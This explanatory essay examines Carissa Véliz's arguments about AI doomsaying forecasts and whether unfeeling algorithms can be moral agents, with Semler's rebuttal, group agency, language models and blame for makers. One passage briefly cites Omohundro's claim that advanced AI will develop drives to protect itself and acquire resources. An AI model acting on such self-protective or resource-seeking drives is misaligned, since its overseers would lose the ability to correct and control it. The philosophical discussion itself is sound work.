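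Véliz thinks people should ask how dangerous the companies that make and use AI are, rather than how dangerous AI is. She told León Krauze of *Letras Libres* (2026) that human beings worried her more than AI. She argues that executives who frighten the public about the AI they are building may hope to be given more power in return for controlling it.

Her questions are worth asking before trusting someone's word. But a forecast can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it. A surgeon who earns money from operations may be right that a patient needs one, and the patient should get a second opinion rather than assume that nothing is wrong. Similarly, Véliz sells books that advise people to distrust predictions, and this does not make her advice wrong. Academics with no AI company to promote also make similar forecasts, and their reasons need to be answered separately.

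Her account of predictions as veiled commands also fits some forecasts better than others. It fits an executive's announcement that everyone will soon use AI, but a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. The warnings about the ozone layer, which Véliz cites as a success, helped prevent the damage they described.

In Nautilus' *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor recommends *Prophecy* and distinguishes doomsaying, which leads to paralysis and resignation, from calls to action, which give people back a sense of purpose. She also thinks AI is dangerous, though perhaps not to all human life, and that looking away from reasonable fears will not help. The same 10% forecast could be doomsaying or a call to action, depending on what people do about it.

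Véliz borrows an example from Hannah Arendt that supports taking some forecasts seriously. Arendt said that arguing with a tyrant's predictions is like arguing with a murderer who says that his victim will be dead tomorrow, when the thing to do is rescue the victim. But a rescuer has to believe that the murderer might succeed. If executives say that what they are building could kill everyone, the example seems to support stopping them, yet Véliz writes in her post that she does not want to stop or even slow down AI. She does want to stop technologies that surveil and predict, and she says that slowing AI down makes sense only if what companies are building is toxic, but executives who make that forecast are claiming that it might be.

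### What a poor forecasting record shows

Véliz calls humanity's record of predicting disruptive events "abysmal". She told Green that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting where their own field is going, and that AI smarter than humans is very far away. Her claim about AI is itself a forecast, though she thinks people should favour experts who are willing to say they don't know.

Her reason is that even the best language models make mistakes no human would make, and that imitating how people use language is far from being smarter than people. But an AI can make such mistakes and still be powerful. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made many inaccurate claims, yet they changed people's minds.

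If she is right that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting their own field, those who expect AI to stay harmless deserve no more trust than those who expect disaster.

Forecasters' poor record is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 10%, and nobody can check that figure against past cases, because humanity has never died out. But forecasters can underestimate risks as well as overestimate them, so the real risk could be higher or lower.

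### Can preparation replace prediction?

Véliz proposes preparing for the future instead of predicting it. She told Green that nobody knows what the world will look like after another hundred years of climate change, so companies should prepare for different outcomes. This is sensible when a precaution is cheap or useful in many situations. For example, a government that keeps a population registry should have a quick way to delete it whether the chance of an invasion is 1% or 10%.

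Expensive precautions, by contrast, require some estimate of likelihood. A city building a sea wall has to decide how high to make it, and money spent on the wall is not available for hospitals. The city needs some idea of which sea levels are likely and which are barely possible, though it does not need an exact forecast. A government deciding whether to delay a powerful AI system also needs some estimate of likelihood. Without one, it would have to prepare equally for every danger anyone could imagine.

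Véliz wants to stop companies and courts from making predictions about individuals, because these can work like a verdict on someone who has done nothing yet. She accepts predictions about populations and thinks they are important for public health and supply chains. Her rule would allow a forecast about human extinction, because it concerns a population.

She has a better argument against the way people use such forecasts. She calls existential threat a trump card that can justify anything, and says some philosophers have defended total surveillance as a way to prevent extinction without counting the harm a totalitarian state would do. She also criticises effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, for weighing the interests of people alive today against those of trillions who might live in the future. She says such comparisons always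 favour the infinite over the real.

This is a serious problem for anyone who would accept mass surveillance to remove a tiny risk to future generations. It is a weaker objection to the forecast in her post, because a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 would threaten billions of people already alive. Someone can take that risk seriously and still refuse to give governments or AI companies unlimited power to deal with it.

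## Must a moral agent be able to feel?

In her paper on moral zombies, Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient. She uses "sentience" to mean the ability to have pleasant or painful experiences. This is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, which means having any experience that feels like something. A creature that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient, so on Véliz's view it could not be a moral agent.

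### The argument from moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary physical copy of a human being that behaves normally but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a moral version, which gives to charity, protects the vulnerable, insults people and betrays them, all without guilt, sympathy or any other feeling. She asks whether it would be acting as a moral agent. Being able to do a great deal of good or harm is not enough to make it one, since a hurricane can do both too.

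Many accounts say that moral agency requires autonomy, but philosophers have used that word in at least eight senses, and Véliz rejects most of them as tests. Tornadoes move around without human help, so that kind of independence cannot be enough. Authenticity cannot be the test either, because people who imitate others instead of following their own convictions are still moral agents. That leaves self-governance, which is the ability to choose one's own values and live by them, and reasons-responsiveness, which is the ability to recognise reasons as reasons and change one's conduct because of them. Véliz thinks these capacities matter mainly because they make a being answerable to others.

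Véliz then argues that responding to a moral reason requires moral understanding, and that understanding harm requires some experience of pain. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping doesn't know how aching arms feel, so it treats the person's struggle as an instruction rather than a reason.

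Véliz calls her view Humean, after David Hume's claim that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. People imagine what an action would do to others, flinch at the thought of injuring them and look forward to making them happy. Without such feelings, she argues, a machine's "values" would only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

Her last premise is that algorithms feel nothing. She admits she cannot prove this, but says she cannot prove it of rocks either. She argues that anyone who thinks an algorithm is sentient has to supply the evidence. She suspects that sentience requires a body, perhaps a biological one. Her argument would not rule out a machine that could feel as a moral agent.

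The foot example does not fully support Véliz's conclusion that moral zombies are incoherent as moral agents. She says only that it is "unclear" whether the zombie responds to the woman's reason. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and one of them could surely step off a stranger's foot because it hurts the stranger. Véliz could reply that such a person has felt grief or fear, and she says that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain. But she would then have to explain why having felt grief lets someone respond to a sore foot, when knowing that the foot hurts is not enough.

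### The objections she anticipated

Véliz answers three objections in the same paper. One is that acting like a moral agent is all it takes to be one, so a machine that limits harm and improves in response to criticism would qualify. She doubts that anyone will build a machine that always behaves like a moral agent, because morality does not reduce to rules. A programmer might try to keep a machine from hurting people by programming it not to make them cry, but then it would not vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but other cases that need exceptions would keep turning up.

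This does not answer the objection, though it may be a good prediction about engineering. The objection is about whether something that behaved perfectly would still lack moral agency, and a moral zombie by definition makes no such mistakes. The prediction also fits rule-following programs better than language models, which learn mostly from examples.

Véliz gives more weight to the practical reply that treating machines as moral agents would excuse the people who build them. This is a reason not to treat machines as moral agents, but it does not show that they are not moral agents. Véliz might not accept the distinction, since she thinks we decide who is a moral agent mainly to know whom to hold accountable.

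Another objection starts from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems will develop "basic drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. A machine with drives may seem close to having moral motivation. Véliz thinks the word "drive" is misleading. A hungry person feels an urge to eat, whereas a machine's "drive" is just a means to the goal its designers gave it. She writes that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "feel the pull of reason".

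The remaining objection is that algorithms are not yet intelligent enough, and that a chess program cannot take up philanthropy because it lacks the skills, not because it lacks feelings. Véliz replies that if the program thought chess frivolous and could act on this, it could at least shut itself off in protest. She also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This is a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence to bring good values. But the thesis also allows for a very intelligent machine whose final goal is to relieve suffering, so Véliz still has to show that such a machine would not really value what it pursued.

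Véliz finds further evidence in psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but feel no remorse. She agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents. She claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is enough, so her view is consistent with the fact that psychopaths feel pleasure and pain. Moral emotions such as guilt may also be necessary, and nobody could have those without being sentient. Not everyone would accept that psychopaths lack full moral agency, since courts generally punish them for their crimes.

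### Semler's unfeeling robot

Semler (2025), one of Véliz's doctoral students, gives a detailed rebuttal in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. Semler argues that they could succeed in principle, and defines a moral agent much as Véliz does, so the two are not just using the term differently. If Semler is right that a moral agent need not be conscious, it need not be sentient either, because anything that feels pain is conscious.

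The robot must first be able to act, and Semler thinks acting requires beliefs, desires and intentions. These often come without feeling. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a craving for one. On a popular account, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and a robot could have desires of that kind.

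The robot also needs moral concepts, including the concept of pain. Semler distinguishes a first-person concept, which depends on knowing how pain feels, from a third-person concept, which people use to think about pain in others. The robot would have only the third-person concept, much as a blind person can have the concept of red. It could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain affects how people behave. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations. On this view, the zombie in Véliz's example would know that the woman's foot hurts and that this is a reason to move.

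Semler divides reasons-responsiveness into three abilities. Suppose a man can take a short route home that will injure a bystander or a longer one that will not. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his decision if the facts change. None of this seems to require a feeling. Semler accepts that people often "feel the pull" of reasons, as Véliz puts it, but denies that every agent must. People sometimes follow an argument against their feelings, and fear or frustration can lead them to act badly. Semler says that if a woman made a series of careful moral decisions without any influence from feelings, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons.

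Moral understanding is harder to give a robot, because someone can follow a moral rulebook without knowing why the rules are right. Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, in which a person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about similar cases. These are all abilities to reason. Semler adds that people often understand the moral importance of suffering they have never experienced. For example, people can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though nobody can imagine what its suffering is like.

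Véliz's paper already contains a possible answer, that some sense of pleasure and pain is enough, and everyone in Semler's examples has that. Semler acknowledges this gap and calls the case for a wholly unfeeling agent somewhat speculative. But Semler also asks why a little experience should make so much difference, since ordinary sadness does not by itself teach anyone what depression is like. Semler thinks psychopaths do not settle the question, because they may be moral agents who behave badly or may be too poor at governing their own conduct to be moral agents.

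Semler then considers whether a robot without feelings would have any motive to act morally. Semler argues that if feelings were the only motive, people would help others only for the pleasure of it, a view most philosophers reject. This is not quite fair to Véliz, who needs the claim that feelings move people, which can be true even if people don't always aim to feel better. A woman who pulls a child out of a pond may act out of fear for the child without aiming to relieve that fear.

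Semler also answers that the robot could simply desire that others be well off. The disagreement is then about what it means to care. A robot could care about someone if caring means having a stable goal that she should do well and acting on it, but not if caring has to be felt. Semler's examples cannot show which account is right, and neither can Véliz's statement that "entities that do not feel cannot value", which assumes what Semler disputes.

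Semler says that anyone who thinks consciousness is necessary for moral agency now has to explain why. Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who say that algorithms are sentient. Both can be right, because someone can doubt that machines feel anything and also doubt that moral agency requires feeling. Semler thanks Véliz for feedback on the paper, so Véliz presumably knew of these objections before it appeared, but she does not seem to have replied to them in print.

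### Companies and states

Companies and states may be moral agents that feel nothing. People blame a company for poisoning a river or a state for starting a war, and they often mean the organisation rather than any one employee or minister. If that blame makes sense, moral agency does not require sentience, and some algorithms might be moral agents too.

One could reply that groups consist of people who do feel. Semler accepts that corporations have conscious members, and that feelings might therefore be necessary for group agency.

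Defenders of group agency answer that a group's beliefs and intentions are not just the sum of its members'. If every member of a committee privately holds the same opinion but nobody has voiced it, it is not the committee's opinion. On a view called interpretivism, something has intentions if we can make good sense of its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it as a whole. We can often predict what a state will do by supposing, for example, that it wants a port and believes its neighbour is weak, without having to find a mind that belongs to the state.

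This shows that a group can have intentions that its members do not share, but not that it would be a moral agent if none of its members could feel. The ministers who decide on a war know what it is like to be hurt, and Véliz could say that the state understands harm through them. A better test would be a company run entirely by software, with no human directors, staff or owners. But people who think that algorithms cannot be moral agents would say the same of this company, so the comparison with groups would not persuade them. Interpretivism also applies very widely, since it makes sense to say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. Véliz accepts that such descriptions can be useful but denies that they make the program a moral agent.

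Groups create a difficulty for Véliz's claim that it is impossible to punish an entity that feels nothing. Courts fine companies, and companies change their behaviour as a result. She could reply that the fines work because they worry managers and cost shareholders money, but she does not appear to have answered the argument from groups.

### What language models can now do

In 2021 Véliz wrote that people cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogramme it. One of her examples was software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States. It looks for people in the poorest areas who have clicked on ads for payday loans, and it cannot ask whether this is right or look for more ethical work. She added that a killer robot could not become a pacifist after considering the consequences of killing.

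Her description fits that software but not the language models of 2026. These models often change an answer when a user points out an oversight, without anyone reprogramming them. They also refuse some tasks and give moral grounds for refusing. If a college asked one to write misleading advertisements for people in debt, it might well decline.

Véliz could reply that developers trained the model to decline, so it is still doing what they designed it to do. She distrusts what AI companies say about their products, so she would hardly take their word that a model has a conscience. But people also learn their values from others, so training does not settle whether a model responds to reasons. A more useful test would be to change the facts of a case and see whether the model's decision changes when it should, then change only the wording and see whether the decision stays the same. A model that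 gave way to any confident argument, good or bad, would fail this test.

Even a model that passed every such test would not refute Véliz's main claim, because she denies that a moral zombie is a moral agent even though it behaves exactly as one would. No behaviour could therefore refute her view of what moral agency is. Bad behaviour cannot support it either, so the college software's inability to quit does not show that feelings are what it lacks.

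Semler's account depends more on evidence about what machines can do. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (January 2025), the doctoral thesis that Véliz supervised, Semler concludes that large language models and systems that learn by trial and error lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only a minimal level of the moral competence a moral agent needs. Later models may be more competent, but it is harder to say whether they have beliefs and intentions, because philosophers disagree about what those are.

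### Would blaming machines excuse their makers?

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 for "mind-less morality". On their view, an agent is morally accountable for any good or evil it causes, but morally responsible only if it also has the right intentions. A program could therefore be accountable for harm without deserving blame. Véliz replies that calling something a moral agent already implies that it is a proper target of praise and blame.

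Part of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. A symposium report by IVADO (2026), a Canadian AI research consortium, explains that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has experiences or moral responsibility. Philosophers usually mean a member of a moral and political community, and people switch between the two meanings in public debate. Semler's thesis distinguishes beings whose actions can be morally wrong from beings that are also responsible for those actions. With that distinction, someone could say that a machine had acted wrongly and still look for a human to blame.

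Véliz fears that people will not look for the humans responsible for a machine's actions, and that developers will then have less reason to be careful. She says that locking a robot in a cell would be a show rather than a punishment. She also writes that people do not feel moral outrage against algorithms, but psychologists have found signs that some people do blame machines. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) draws on 36 studies and finds that human-like behaviour and cultural context, among other things, can lead people to see machines as moral agents. If so, Véliz is wrong about how people react, but her fear is more realistic than she suggests, because people who blame a machine may not look for the humans responsible.

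However, people can be held responsible even if machines are agents. An officer who orders a massacre is responsible for it even though the soldiers who carry it out are moral agents too. A company that released a dangerous artificial agent could be responsible in the same way. Calling the machine a tool also doesn't identify who is to blame. If diagnostic software harms a patient, the developer, the hospital and the doctor can each blame the others. Véliz says people are "fully responsible for the tools they create and use", but a knife-maker is not fully responsible for a stabbing, so someone still has to decide how much responsibility each person bears.

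Making a company pay for the harm its AI system caused would meet much of Véliz's concern, and nobody would have to settle whether the system could feel. The philosopher Christian List tentatively argues in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or some arrangement transfers liability for what they do, or both.

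Semler and Véliz also agree more about how to use AI than about what moral agency is. Semler argues that handing moral decisions to AI is wrong even when its answers are accurate, because what should be a moral action becomes mere behaviour. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025), Semler adds that some decisions should stay with human beings even if developers build moral agents without consciousness. Such agents would have no feelings and a different moral status from people, and Semler thinks these differences matter for relationships and responsibility. A defendant, for example, might reasonably want a judge who knows what it would be like to lose her freedom. Semler can give that reason for keeping human judges even if a robot judge would be a moral agent, whereas Véliz's argument against robot judges depends on moral agency requiring feeling.
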